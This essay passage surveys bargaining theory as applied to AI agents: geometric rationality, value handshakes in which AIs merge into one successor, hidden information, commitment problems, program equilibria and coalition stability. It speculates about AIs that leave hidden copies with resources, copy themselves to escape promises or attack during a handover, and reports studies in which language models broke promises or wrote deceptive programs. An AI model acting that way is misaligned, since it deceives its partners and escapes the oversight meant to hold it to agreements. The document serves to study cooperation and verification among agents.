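The mathematician Scott Garrabrant gives the example of a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are choosing where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob feels more strongly, so they would choose Boston. Then Bob learns that he has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California. He would like California far more than either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if he gets the job. If he doesn't, they will go to Atlanta, because the plan as a whole already favours Bob.

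So the couple prefers Boston to Atlanta, but prefers an 80 per cent chance of California and a 20 per cent chance of Atlanta to the same gamble with Boston in place of Atlanta. These preferences violate the independence axiom.

Garrabrant calls this way of choosing geometric rationality. A group ranks its options by a weighted geometric average of its members' expected utilities. With two equally weighted members, this amounts to multiplying their expected utilities, which is Nash's rule with the disagreement point at zero. For example, suppose Atlanta, Boston and California are worth 3, 2 and 2 to Alice, and 1, 4 and 10 to Bob.

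| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.8 | 17.6 |

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had earlier found a similar problem with mergers of AIs. His AIs have the same aims as the pair that needed 90 per cent of the universe for paperclips or staples, but each needs only 60 per cent. Both can fail, either through a ruinous war or by splitting the universe in half. Suppose a merged AI would have a 95 per cent chance of success with paperclips and a 94 per cent chance with staples. If it maximised the sum of the two utilities, it would always make paperclips, so the staple AI would foresee this and refuse to merge. A coin toss would give the AIs expected utilities of 0.475 and 0.47, which could easily be better for both than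 war. As in the 90 per cent case, a merged AI that satisfies independence cannot prefer the toss.

Dai concluded that two rational AIs might be willing to merge only if the resulting AI were irrational by the usual standard, and that the standard therefore needed widening. Critics have replied that the expected-utility axioms can accommodate these cases.

### Attempts to save independence

A commenter on Garrabrant's post suggested that Dai's AIs first toss a trusted coin, then build an ordinary maximiser for the winner. This is the same answer as the one given for Ngo's cake, and here too the group has a single utility function only after the toss.

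Another commenter suggested that Alice and Bob's joint utility function should depend on the facts. Atlanta after a failed job application is a different outcome from Atlanta with no application, so the couple can value the two differently and still obey the axioms. But their choice also depends on how likely the job had once seemed. With the numbers above, if the chance of the job had been only 10 per cent, they would have planned to go to Boston if it fell through, because that plan has a product of 9.2 against 5.51 for Atlanta. The joint utility function would have to depend on that earlier probability too. If descriptions of outcomes include such details, almost any pattern of choice fits some utility function, so the fit is no longer good evidence about whether a group is one agent.

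A better reply is that the couple has fixed weights within any one plan. By the formula for weights under Nash's rule, Alice's utility counts 8.2/2.2, or about 3.7, times as much as Bob's in the plan with the 80 per cent chance. An expected-utility maximiser with those weights would also choose California if the job came through and Atlanta if it didn't. If there were no chance of the job, Alice's utility would count only twice as much as Bob's, and a maximiser with those weights would choose Boston. The couple violates independence only across different bargains, because its weights change from one to another, much as the AIs' weights changed with the theorem AI's outside offer.

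Side payments would remove even that difference. One critic argued that Alice and Bob would both do better with insurance, under which they move to Boston if the job falls through and Bob more than compensates Alice for her disappointment. Garrabrant agrees that if they can transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum of their utilities at that rate and settle the rest with payments. He chose a large, lifelong decision as his example because such payments are often impossible for decisions of that kind.

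The same critic objected to saying that a couple has preferences. On this view, the couple has a decision rule, which may be a sensible compromise but should not count as rational preference unless it satisfies the axioms. Garrabrant asked why Bob should be able to have preferences if the couple can't. Individual people also violate independence, as in a well-known pattern found by Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain million euros to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of one million removed from both options. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that this pattern is reasonable, because a certain million offers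 a security that neither option in the second choice does. Even if it is not reasonable, we still regard a person who chooses this way as one agent.

### Keeping to the plan

The usual defence of independence is that anyone who violates it can be exploited. Suppose Alice and Bob adopt their plan and Bob fails to get the job. Someone could then charge them a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston, the city they would choose if those were the only options. If they pay, they have lost money undoing their own decision, and someone who could get them to keep switching back and forth could take more.

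Garrabrant replies that they wouldn't pay. They still count the possible life in California as part of what Bob received, even though it didn't happen. Decision theorists call an agent updateless if it follows the plan it would have chosen before learning how things turned out, instead of choosing again from the remaining options. Garrabrant extends this to a case where Alice and Bob made no plan for failure because they thought the job was certain. If the offer then fell through, they could ask what they would have agreed to beforehand, and do that.

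*On The Independence Axiom* explains a 1988 result by Peter Hammond that makes the exploitation argument precise. Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and its choice at each point depends only on what is still possible. An agent can therefore drop independence and still carry out its plans if its choices also depend on possibilities that have passed. Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. A sophisticated chooser instead predicts what it will want later and makes only plans it will follow. It can't be led in circles either, but it may have to settle for a plan that looked worse at the start.

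The money-pump argument therefore doesn't show that every rational agent must satisfy independence. But resolute choice is harder for a couple than for a person. When the job falls through, Bob would gain 3 by moving to Boston and has nothing left to gain from keeping his promise. A resolute person only has to stick to an earlier judgement, whereas Alice has to rely on Bob to act against his present interests. Geometric rationality gives a group a coherent way to be fair across possible futures, but it does not make the arrangement stable. A sophisticated couple would foresee that Bob might insist on Boston and plan for it.

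### Coalitional agency

Richard Ngo sees this problem as a reason to look for a different account of joint agency. His cake example showed that a joint utility function leaves members unprotected after they merge and rewards them for lying beforehand. He suggests that members instead agree on what economists call an incentive-compatible decision procedure, one that each member does best by following.

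The familiar example is "I cut, you choose". Suppose Alice and Bob are sharing a cake that is half chocolate and half vanilla. Alice likes both halves equally, and Bob likes only chocolate. Alice cuts the cake into two pieces she values equally, so she is sure of half its value whichever piece Bob takes. She doesn't need to know Bob's tastes or trust what he says about them.

The procedure protects both Alice and Bob, but it may be wasteful. If Alice cuts across both flavours, Bob gets half the chocolate. If she had separated the flavours, he could have had all of it without making her worse off, but she has no reason to cut the cake that way unless she knows what he likes. A group that uses such a procedure may have to give up some efficiency, and perhaps representability, in return for stability.

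Ngo lists other simple procedures. Each member could control one type of decision, or the group could pick a member at random to decide, hold a vote, or let one member choose whom to delegate to. The members would bargain over which procedure to adopt, not over outcomes. Ngo argues that bargainers can't make a complete plan because they can't foresee every situation they will face, but a procedure can still deal with the unforeseen ones. This addresses a weakness in the lasting bargains considered so far, which work only in situations their terms cover.

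To count as an agent, the group would still need something like beliefs and goals. Ngo looks for them in active inference, a theory from neuroscience on which the brain constantly predicts its own inputs and sometimes acts to make a prediction come true. In the standard theory, the system averages conflicting predictions, giving more weight to its more confident parts, so a part could gain influence by exaggerating its confidence. Ngo would replace this averaging with three mechanisms. Members would trade in a prediction market, whose prices would serve as the group's beliefs. They would bid in auctions for the right to carry out plans. They would also vote on what to value, perhaps by random ballot, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

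Random ballots encourage members to form coalitions. Two members with different favourites can both gain by switching their votes to a compromise that each likes nearly as much as its own favourite. But members who expect to bargain may start with extreme demands to win larger concessions, so this part of the design does not fully prevent threats.

The central hypothesis is that expected-utility maximisers who bargain over procedures would, in many cases, arrive at something like this combination of markets, auctions and votes. Nobody has proved this, and Ngo describes the work as vague and tentative. He counts Critch's result as support for the hypothesis because the members in it in effect bet their influence on their predictions, as traders in a market do. But that result assumes a binding agreement to maximise a weighted sum, so it gives little support to the claim that members would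 choose auctions or votes.

One commenter doubted that agents need to be built from separate members, since a single agent could choose to listen to others and act as their coalition would wish. Another repeated the argument for merging into an expected-utility maximiser, after a coin toss if necessary, as the way to reach the Pareto frontier. Ngo's case therefore depends on how far real bargainers fall short of ideal ones, through lies, broken promises and unforeseen situations.

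Ngo had applied the idea to a single mind in *Coalitional agency* (2024). He treats an agent's goals as members that try to preserve themselves, and supposes that they bargain with a further goal of making the whole set more systematic. An old goal can keep its influence because it secured a good bargain early, much as childhood goals still shape an adult's life. Ngo asks what could make such bargains binding without outside enforcement. He tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments can hardly expect its future self to keep its current ones. He also worries that if every member has a say in every decision, the agent may decay as large organisations do, with its parts losing their clear boundaries.

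These problems remain open. A recent project in Ngo's research stream at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, treats the relationship between a person's past, present and future selves as a game in which the players' interests only partly coincide.

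## How separate agents could merge, and what stops them

Most of the bargains described so far work only if the members keep their promises, and a member who later loses a coin toss or gets a better offer has a reason to break them. The theorem AI and the medicine AI could remove that temptation by building a new agent that pursues the agreed blend of their aims and giving it everything they own.

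In *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, Dai (2008) reached this idea by comparing AIs with companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, which arise because managers and staff have interests of their own and have to be monitored.

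AIs could avoid the agency costs too. Two of them could build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and assets to it. The new AI would have no private interests to monitor. Its makers would need to check it only once, while building it, whereas trading partners need contracts for as long as they trade. If the check took as many resources as a thousand contracts, the merger would break even after a thousand deals. This comparison assumes that the new AI keeps its aims. If it keeps learning and rewriting itself, the check must also cover all its later versions.

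Dai suggested that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into one, which would leave no separate AI to check its work. Minds that can't merge but can modify themselves could get the same result by all adopting one combined utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to confirm that everyone had done it. This process might stop at two groups, because there would be no third party left to confirm the last change.

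### The value handshake

The best-known version comes from the blogger Scott Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018). Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed* notes that he published it on April Fools' Day, which gave him plausible deniability, but that people who write about AI still discuss it seriously. In Alexander's example, humans make an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy make one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. When the two meet, they could fight. Both can predict that the paperclip AI would have a 60 per cent chance of winning, so they would learn nothing new by fighting. Fighting would also use up resources, leave the winner open to attack by others, and tempt the loser to destroy everything before it was defeated.

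Alexander proposed that two AIs rewrite themselves as one superintelligence that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. In this "value handshake", the AIs combine their values in proportion to their strength.

He thought this better than a treaty that gives each AI half the universe. Suppose 100 star systems can each yield two loads of paperclips or one of thumbtacks, and another 100 can each yield one load of paperclips or two of thumbtacks. If each AI gets half of each kind, it makes 150 loads of its own product. A merged AI could use each system for the product it yields more of and make 200 loads of each. The AIs could get the same result by dividing the systems and then trading, but they would have to negotiate and police the trades. The merged AI would also act as one against any outsider who threatened it.

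### A merger from start to finish

The two AIs would first have to estimate what each could get without a deal, which is their disagreement point. They would then bargain over the weights, for instance using Nash's rule.

The 60 and 40 in Alexander's story are shares of the finished universe, and using them as weights could produce a different split. If each AI's utility is proportional to its output, the merged AI would make only paperclips from any material equally suited to both products, as with Ngo's cake. If each AI's utility rises with the logarithm of its share, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 do produce a 60–40 split.

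Next, the agents would design the successor. Its program would have to combine their aims and beliefs, which may mean letting each agent's weight shift as its predictions succeed or fail. Both agents would then verify the successor, which Dai expected to be much easier than proving what an existing AI is running. An existing AI controls the machine that others would inspect, so it might show them one program while running another. The successor can start on a machine that both sides have examined.

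The handover is more dangerous. If the paperclip AI transfers its resources first, the thumbtack AI can keep its own and still get a share of what the paperclip AI's factories produce. Both AIs can foresee this, so neither wants to go first.

Finally, the originals shut down or rewrite themselves. Each would want proof that the other had not left a copy running with hidden resources. This proof is hard to give, because an AI would have to show that no such copy exists anywhere.

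The difficulties in merging all arise before the merger is complete. A completed merger passes all four tests of unity. The successor has one utility function and one decision process, has all the information its makers had, and can plan for the whole future at once. It is stable because no member remains who could leave or reopen the deal.

### Hidden information

Before they can merge, the AIs have to agree on terms, and each knows things about itself that the other doesn't. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this private knowledge can prevent deals that would benefit both sides, even in the simplest case of one seller, one buyer and one object. Suppose the theorem AI owns a server that the medicine AI wants to buy, and both value money equally. Each knows what the server is worth to itself, but only how likely each possible value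 is for the other.

Ideally, the server would change hands whenever it was worth more to the medicine AI. Neither AI would have a reason to lie about its value or expect to lose by taking part, and no outsider would have to contribute money. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure achieves all of this if the two ranges of possible values overlap and every value within them is possible. The theorem covers every kind of haggling, because a referee could ask both parties for their values and then play any haggling game for them exactly as they would have played it.

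If both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, perfect trading would produce an average gain of 1/6. The best procedure produces 9/64, or about 84 per cent of that, and the server changes hands only if it is worth at least 1/4 more to the buyer than to the seller. The parties can reach this figure by each naming a price at the same moment and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. Each has reason to exaggerate. If the server is worth 0.4 to the theorem AI and 0.6 to the medicine AI, the theorem AI asks for about 0.52 and the medicine AI offers about 0.48, so they fail to trade and miss a gain of 0.2.

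An outsider could make trade perfect, but only with a subsidy of 1/6, as much as the trade itself is worth. Suppose the buyer pays what the seller says the server is worth, and the seller receives what the buyer says it is worth. Neither can improve its own price by lying, so both tell the truth. But each then gains the full difference between the two values, and the outsider has to pay for one of those gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other perfect procedure needs a smaller subsidy.

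Traders can do fairly well with much cruder methods. Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, calculated that if someone fixes the price at 1/2 and lets the two accept or refuse, the average gain is 1/8, or 75 per cent of the maximum. When both values come from the same distribution, whatever its shape, a price equal to the mean secures at least half of the possible gains. Hidden information therefore reduces the gains from trade more than it prevents trade altogether. But a merger happens only once, and two AIs that make incompatible demands lose everything it would have brought them. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026) lists company mergers among the negotiations that this kind of secrecy hinders.

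AIs might be able to escape the theorem by showing each other their utility functions, since it applies only to values that the other party can't see. But they might not want to. In political science, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) describes how Russia and Japan went to war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better information about both armies and would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians would not have believed mere announcements about the quality of Japan's forces, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made it less likely to succeed. Similarly, an AI that opened its code to prove its strength might show its rival how to attack it.

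The AIs could also agree on a trading procedure before they know what they will want. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that an earlier result by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet shows efficient trade is possible without a subsidy if people may sometimes expect to lose from the procedure once they know their own values. Two AIs that don't yet know which of them will need next year's servers could both gain by agreeing to such a procedure now. Next year, one of them may regret agreeing, so the procedure works only if neither can leave.

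### Broken promises

Fearon asked why rational states go to war. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer. Suppose the war in Alexander's story would leave each AI worse off by the equivalent of a tenth of the universe. The paperclip AI then expects 60 − 10 = 50 per cent from fighting, and the thumbtack AI expects 40 − 10 = 30 per cent. Any settlement that gives the paperclip AI between 50 and 70 per cent is better for both. Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational parties might still fight. They may have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, as in 1904, or they may be unable to commit to a deal.

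He illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Repeated dealings usually help people cooperate because they can punish a cheat next time, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't punish his killer.

Whether any peace can hold depends on how much each side gains by striking first. Suppose the paperclip AI would win 75 per cent of the time if it attacked first, but only 45 per cent of the time if the thumbtack AI did. If we subtract 10 points for each side's losses from war, a surprise attack would get the paperclip AI 75 − 10 = 65 per cent and the thumbtack AI 55 − 10 = 45 per cent. To keep the peace, a settlement would have to give them at least those shares, which add up to 110 per cent. Both would still prefer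 a 60–40 split to open war, but neither could rely on the other to stick to it.

A shift in power can have the same effect. A declining state may attack a rising one because, as Fearon puts it, "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later. The rising state would promise to limit its future demands, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is strong. An AI whose rival is about to finish a much larger data centre is in a similar position to the declining state.

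Things worth bargaining over are often sources of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that neither wanted. The same fear could stop an AI from handing over its first factory to a successor that its rival might still seize. Fearon adds that such wars require a transfer that changes the odds of winning in one large jump. If the parties can divide the territory finely enough, they can adjust after each small transfer. Two merging AIs could likewise hand over their resources in many small instalments, each waiting for the other before continuing.

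Dai gives an example of how much depends on enforcement. Suppose everyone knows that country A would conquer country B with a probability of 0.9, at a cost of $1 trillion to each. If they could enforce agreements, they could roll a ten-sided die instead and save $2 trillion between them. If they can't, A will go to war anyway when it loses the roll. B's chance of being conquered is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so B does better to refuse the roll. B might surrender in return for compensation for giving up its 10 per cent chance of avoiding conquest, but after taking over, A could simply take the compensation back.

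Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that two countries that can't divide a prize face a commitment problem, because a lottery could give each a chance at the prize if both could be held to the result. Likewise, the coin tosses that let agents with a flat frontier merge work only if the agents can be held to the result.

A successor that already controls both armies can enforce the result of any die roll. Merging therefore has an advantage over trading, because the commitment problem lasts only until the handover is complete, rather than for as long as the agents trade. But an AI that could gain enough by attacking during the handover would not let it finish.

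### Minds without a separate utility function

Dai's original proposal takes a weighted average of two utility functions, but AI systems built from neural networks don't come with a written utility function. Critics have objected that even if an advanced AI behaves like a maximiser, its utility function may be spread through the network and hard to extract. One critic compared AIs that read each other's source code to people who try to cooperate by studying each other's brain scans.

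Dai replied that the AIs would not have to write their utility functions as formulas. They would only have to isolate the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes, and the successor could then maximise a weighted average of the outputs. He conceded that they would probably need to look inside those parts to choose the weights. (Two networks' scores have no common unit, any more than Bill's and Jack's utilities did.)

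Dai expects competition to favour other AIs over one whose values are too entangled with the rest of it to isolate. Some AI with cleanly separable values should be nearly as intelligent, and its ability to merge would more than make up for the difference. He has also argued more broadly, without mentioning utility functions, that AI developers can explore far more kinds of mind than biological evolution has, that some of those minds will be much better at cooperating than people are, and that cooperation wins contests. Two AIs could also negotiate over a successor with compromise values without extracting their own.

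A critic of the argument from competition pointed out that evolution also favors those who benefit from others' cooperation without contributing to it. Dai answered that he meant cooperation with some mechanism to ensure that it was mutual, but the AIs lack such a mechanism. It may even be easier for software than for people to break a promise and disappear, since software can copy itself elsewhere. Competition also takes time, so Dai's reply gives a reason to expect mergeable AIs eventually, but it doesn't give today's neural networks a way to verify a successor's aims, which is the step that makes merging more efficient than trading.

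### Programs that read each other

Agents might get some of the benefits of a merger while remaining separate if each could see how the other decides. The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two rational players who meet once both defect and get 1 each.

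In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before it moves. He called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. One example is a pair in which both programs are "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". Both players then get 3. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other player's program defects.

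Tennenholtz also proved what game theorists call a folk theorem, which shows that programs like this can in effect support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. Programs that read each other's code can therefore enforce a deal, but the players still have to bargain over which one.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call this program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes two such programs, one in C++ and one in Python, that defect against each other even though they follow the same rule. A more flexible program could run the other one to see what it does. But if both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever reaches a decision.

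Barasz and colleagues use proof instead of simulation. Their FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. As long as the proof system is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots play each other, since each seems to need the other to cooperate first.

Two FairBots will cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose a formal system can prove that *if* it has a proof of some statement, then the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both FairBots cooperate". If there is a proof of it, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and the statement will be true. The system can prove this from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem,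 it can therefore prove that both cooperate, so both find the proof and cooperate. This works even if the two programs are written in different languages.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everybody, even though it could get 5 by defecting against them. A variant called PrudentBot defects against these programs, because it cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects.

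The original proofs allow unlimited searching, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* extends them to programs with limited computing power. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a simpler way to avoid the endless loop. The program cooperates without simulating its opponent in a small fraction of cases, say 5 per cent, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. When two of these programs meet, the nested simulations continue for about 20 levels on average until one cooperates unconditionally, and then every program above it in the chain cooperates too. However, a program that always defects can exploit this one 5 per cent of the time.

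In practice, programs have had trouble understanding each other. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which any program could enter and read its opponents' code. The three most successful programs ignored the code and played at random.

Even if agents can read each other's code perfectly, a deal between them is stable in the long run only under strict conditions. The code that each party reads must be the code that runs. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that commitment through code is less reliable when others can't inspect all of it or when its owner can change it after they inspect it. The program must also control everything its owner could use to break the deal, including copies on other machines, and must still do so if one party becomes much stronger. If any of these conditions fails, the agents have only a truce, which lasts until one of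 them can gain by attacking.

### Commitments by today's AI agents

Language models can now read the code of some strategies and predict whether they will cooperate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when every name in the code was scrambled. Newer models would probably do better, but none of these strategies was written to mislead. In a second experiment, AI agents wrote programs to play against each other, and those told to deceive wrote some programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead. The experiments also assumed that every player saw its opponent's real code.

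Glass used plain English instead of code. In his game, one player either splits a sum equally with another or takes it all, and each player's strategy is a short document. A language model reads both documents and determines which choice the first player's strategy implies. Among nine strategies, the best was to share with exactly those who would share with you. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. This shows that conditional cooperation can do well when strategies are visible, but players could not publish one strategy and follow another, because the model carried out whatever they had written.

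AI agents often break promises when nothing enforces them. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical language models cross a board of coloured squares. Entering a square required a chip of its colour, and each player started with plenty of one colour and none of the other. The players could make non-binding promises to supply chips for each other's later moves. Across six models, the players failed to keep an average of 32 per cent of these promises, ranging from 1 per cent for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for the smaller of two Qwen models. Some of the failures were deliberate, while in others the player had run out of chips.

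Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate contracts that a computer enforced, and their joint score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both finished 61 per cent of the time without a contract and 79 per cent with one that the computer could execute directly. When a language model had to interpret the players' conversation instead, both finished only 46 per cent of the time, apparently because the players relied too much on the contract and stopped making the extra trades they needed. The models tested are well behind the best of late 2026, so the exact rates of promise-breaking may be out of date.

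Some promises fail because the agent never had the means to keep them, as when a chatbot offers to check back tomorrow but nothing will run it then. *Empty Commitments* (2026) proposes ways to measure how often this happens. To rely on an AI's promise, a partner has to know what the AI can do as well as what it intends.

The most ambitious recent scheme enforces a contract regardless of the agent's intentions. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) run an agent inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, which controls everything the agent can do under the contract. Before each action, the agent must supply a proof that the action keeps to the contract. A small program checks the proof and allows the action only if the proof is valid.

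In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI to arrange a trip. The contract allows it to spend at most €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. The AI tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but it can't prove that the hotel has the required rating, so the booking doesn't go through. The Airlock also holds the agency's €300 fee and releases it when the AI proves that the job is done, so the family can't refuse to pay.

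For ordinary contracts, this answers the objection about neural networks, because nobody has to read the agent's mind. It also partly answers Dai's question about who could act as the third party for the last two groups. According to Ciliberto and colleagues, anyone can host the Airlock, because both parties can verify what software it is running. They would still have to trust the hardware that reports this and the contract's description of how its tools affect the world. So far the scheme covers one agent under one contract. It also controls only what passes through the Airlock, so an AI with factories or copies of itself elsewhere could use them to attack its partner without breaking the contract.

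## Coalitions inside a larger group

Two agents either reach a deal or stay separate. With three, two can reach a deal that leaves out the third, so an outsider may face two agents (the pair acting as one, and the third) instead of one or three. Two-party bargaining theory doesn't cover this case because it only compares full agreement with none.

Suppose a weather-forecasting AI joins the theorem AI and the medicine AI in the data centre. Whether all three stay in one deal depends on what each possible coalition could do without the rest.

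### What each coalition can secure alone

The economist Debraj Ray, in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, starts from the characteristic function, which assigns to every coalition the payoffs its members could get for themselves. If members can pay each other, the function only needs to give one number for each coalition, its worth v(S), which the members can divide as they like. For example, Bullard (2025), in *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, suggests dividing AI agents into teams by setting each coalition's worth equal to the value of the tasks its members have the skills to do.

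A characteristic function v is superadditive if two coalitions with no members in common can always make at least as much together as apart, so that v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T). Splitting the whole group into smaller ones then can't increase the total, but some members may still do better by leaving. The core is the set of divisions of the whole group's worth in which every coalition receives at least what it could make alone, so none has a reason to leave.

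Suppose the three AIs can make 12 together and nothing alone. If any pair can make 7, an equal division is in the core, since each AI gets 4 and each pair already has 8. Unequal divisions are also in the core as long as no AI gets more than 5, which would leave the other two with less than 7.

If a pair can make 9, any two AIs can reject the equal division, leave, and take 4.5 each. No unequal division works either. Call the three shares x, y and z. To keep every pair from leaving, we need

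x + y ≥ 9, y + z ≥ 9 and x + z ≥ 9.

Adding these gives 2(x + y + z) ≥ 27. But the shares add up to 12, so the left side is 24. The core is therefore empty, which means that under any division some pair gains by leaving.

The same addition works for any numbers. If the whole group makes V and each pair makes p, a stable division requires 3p ≤ 2V, so p must be at most two-thirds of V. In this example, that limit is 8. When p is within the limit and a member alone makes no more than a third of V, the equal division is stable.

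The game with pairs worth 9 is still superadditive, and the AIs together lose 3 whenever a pair breaks away. But whichever pair forms, the AI left out can offer one of its members more. If the theorem AI and the medicine AI agree to take 4.5 each, the weather AI can offer the theorem AI 5 and keep 4. The medicine AI, now left with nothing, can then offer the weather AI 4.5, and so on.

### Why a fair division may not hold

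The best-known proposal for dividing a group's worth fairly is the Shapley value, named after Lloyd Shapley. If members join the group one at a time, each can be credited with the amount by which its arrival raises the group's worth. A member's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of arrival.

Suppose now that the theorem AI owns all the machines and needs one partner to run them. It makes 12 with either partner or both, and the partners can make nothing without it. The theorem AI adds 12 unless it arrives first, which happens in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 8. Each partner adds 12 only when it arrives second, after the theorem AI, so its Shapley value is 2.

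Under the Shapley value, the theorem AI and the medicine AI get 10 between them, but they could make 12 by dropping the weather AI. The only division in the core gives the theorem AI everything, because the medicine AI and the weather AI can always undercut each other. The Shapley value gives each member the average of what it would add across all the orders in which the members could join, including those in which the other possible partner hasn't yet joined. A coalition deciding whether to leave only compares its present share with what it could make on its own.

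### Which coalitions form

When the core is empty, some subgroup could do better on its own whatever the division, but it doesn't follow that the subgroup will leave. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, survey attempts to predict what members will do, and many of the predictions depend on the rules of negotiation.

In one standard procedure, whoever rejects an offer makes the next one, and nobody can leave a coalition after joining it. If any two of three patient AIs can make 9 and all three can make 12, two of them form a pair and split the 9 about equally. They leave out the third because it could hold out for an equal share of the 12, which would reduce their own shares from about 4.5 to 4 each.

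The result changes if members can renegotiate with the consent of everyone in the existing deal. A pair still forms first, but its 9 is safe, so it can admit the third AI and bargain over only the extra 3. If the three split that equally, they end up with 5.5, 5.5 and 1. All three are now in one coalition, but this division is outside the core because the weather AI and either of its partners have 6.5 between them and could make 9 as a pair. Only the earlier agreement prevents them from leaving.

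A hedonic game is a simpler model in which each member cares only about which others are in its coalition. An outcome is a partition, which places every member in exactly one bloc, possibly alone. Our three AIs play such a game if every coalition has to share equally, so that each gets 4.5 in a pair, 4 in the full group and 0 alone. Even in this small case, which partition is stable depends on the definition of stability.

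| Kind of stability | What upsets a partition | Stable partitions | Blocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Some members would all do better by forming a new bloc | Any pair, with the third AI alone | 2 |
| Nash | One member would do better by moving to another bloc or going alone | All three together | 1 |
| Individual | One member would do better by moving, and nobody in the bloc it joins would lose | Either of the above | 1 or 2 |

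The full group is Nash stable because no AI wants to leave by itself, though any two would like to leave together. A pair is individually stable because its members would lose by admitting the third AI, even though the third wants to join.

Sometimes no partition is stable. Suppose the theorem AI would most like to work with the medicine AI, the medicine AI with the weather AI, and the weather AI with the theorem AI. Each prefers any partner to working alone, and working alone to a group of three. Whichever pair forms, one of its members prefers the AI left outside, which would accept. Brandl, Brandt and Strobel show that stable partitions can fail to exist under all three definitions, even when each member rates its bloc by averaging how much it values those in it. *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* reports that deciding whether a stable partition exists is NP-complete for all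 three, so no known method is fast in every large case.

 *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (2012) lists two further definitions as well, so the table could be longer.

### When outsiders' choices matter

A characteristic function leaves out how the outsiders organise themselves, which often matters. Ray and Vohra's survey gives two examples with almost the same payoffs. In the first, three firms sell the same product, and the price falls as their total output rises. In the second, three parties pay for something that benefits them all, as three neighbours might pay for a flood wall.

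| Partition | Payoffs to the firms | Payoffs to the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | 12 each | 12 each |
| One alone, two together | 16 for the one alone, 8 each for the pair | 16 for the one alone, 7 each for the pair |
| All apart | 9 each | 6 each |

In both cases, a member that leaves gets 16 instead of 12 as long as the other two stay together. *Equilibrium Binding Agreements* (Ray and Vohra, 1997) offers a way to work out whether they will. In its model, everyone starts in one negotiating room, and any group can leave permanently for a room of its own. People in the same room can make binding agreements, but each room acts independently of the others. Before leaving, a group has to predict whether it will split further, and whether those it leaves behind will. The analysis therefore starts with everyone apart and works back to larger groups, counting a departure as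 a threat only if it leads to a stable partition.

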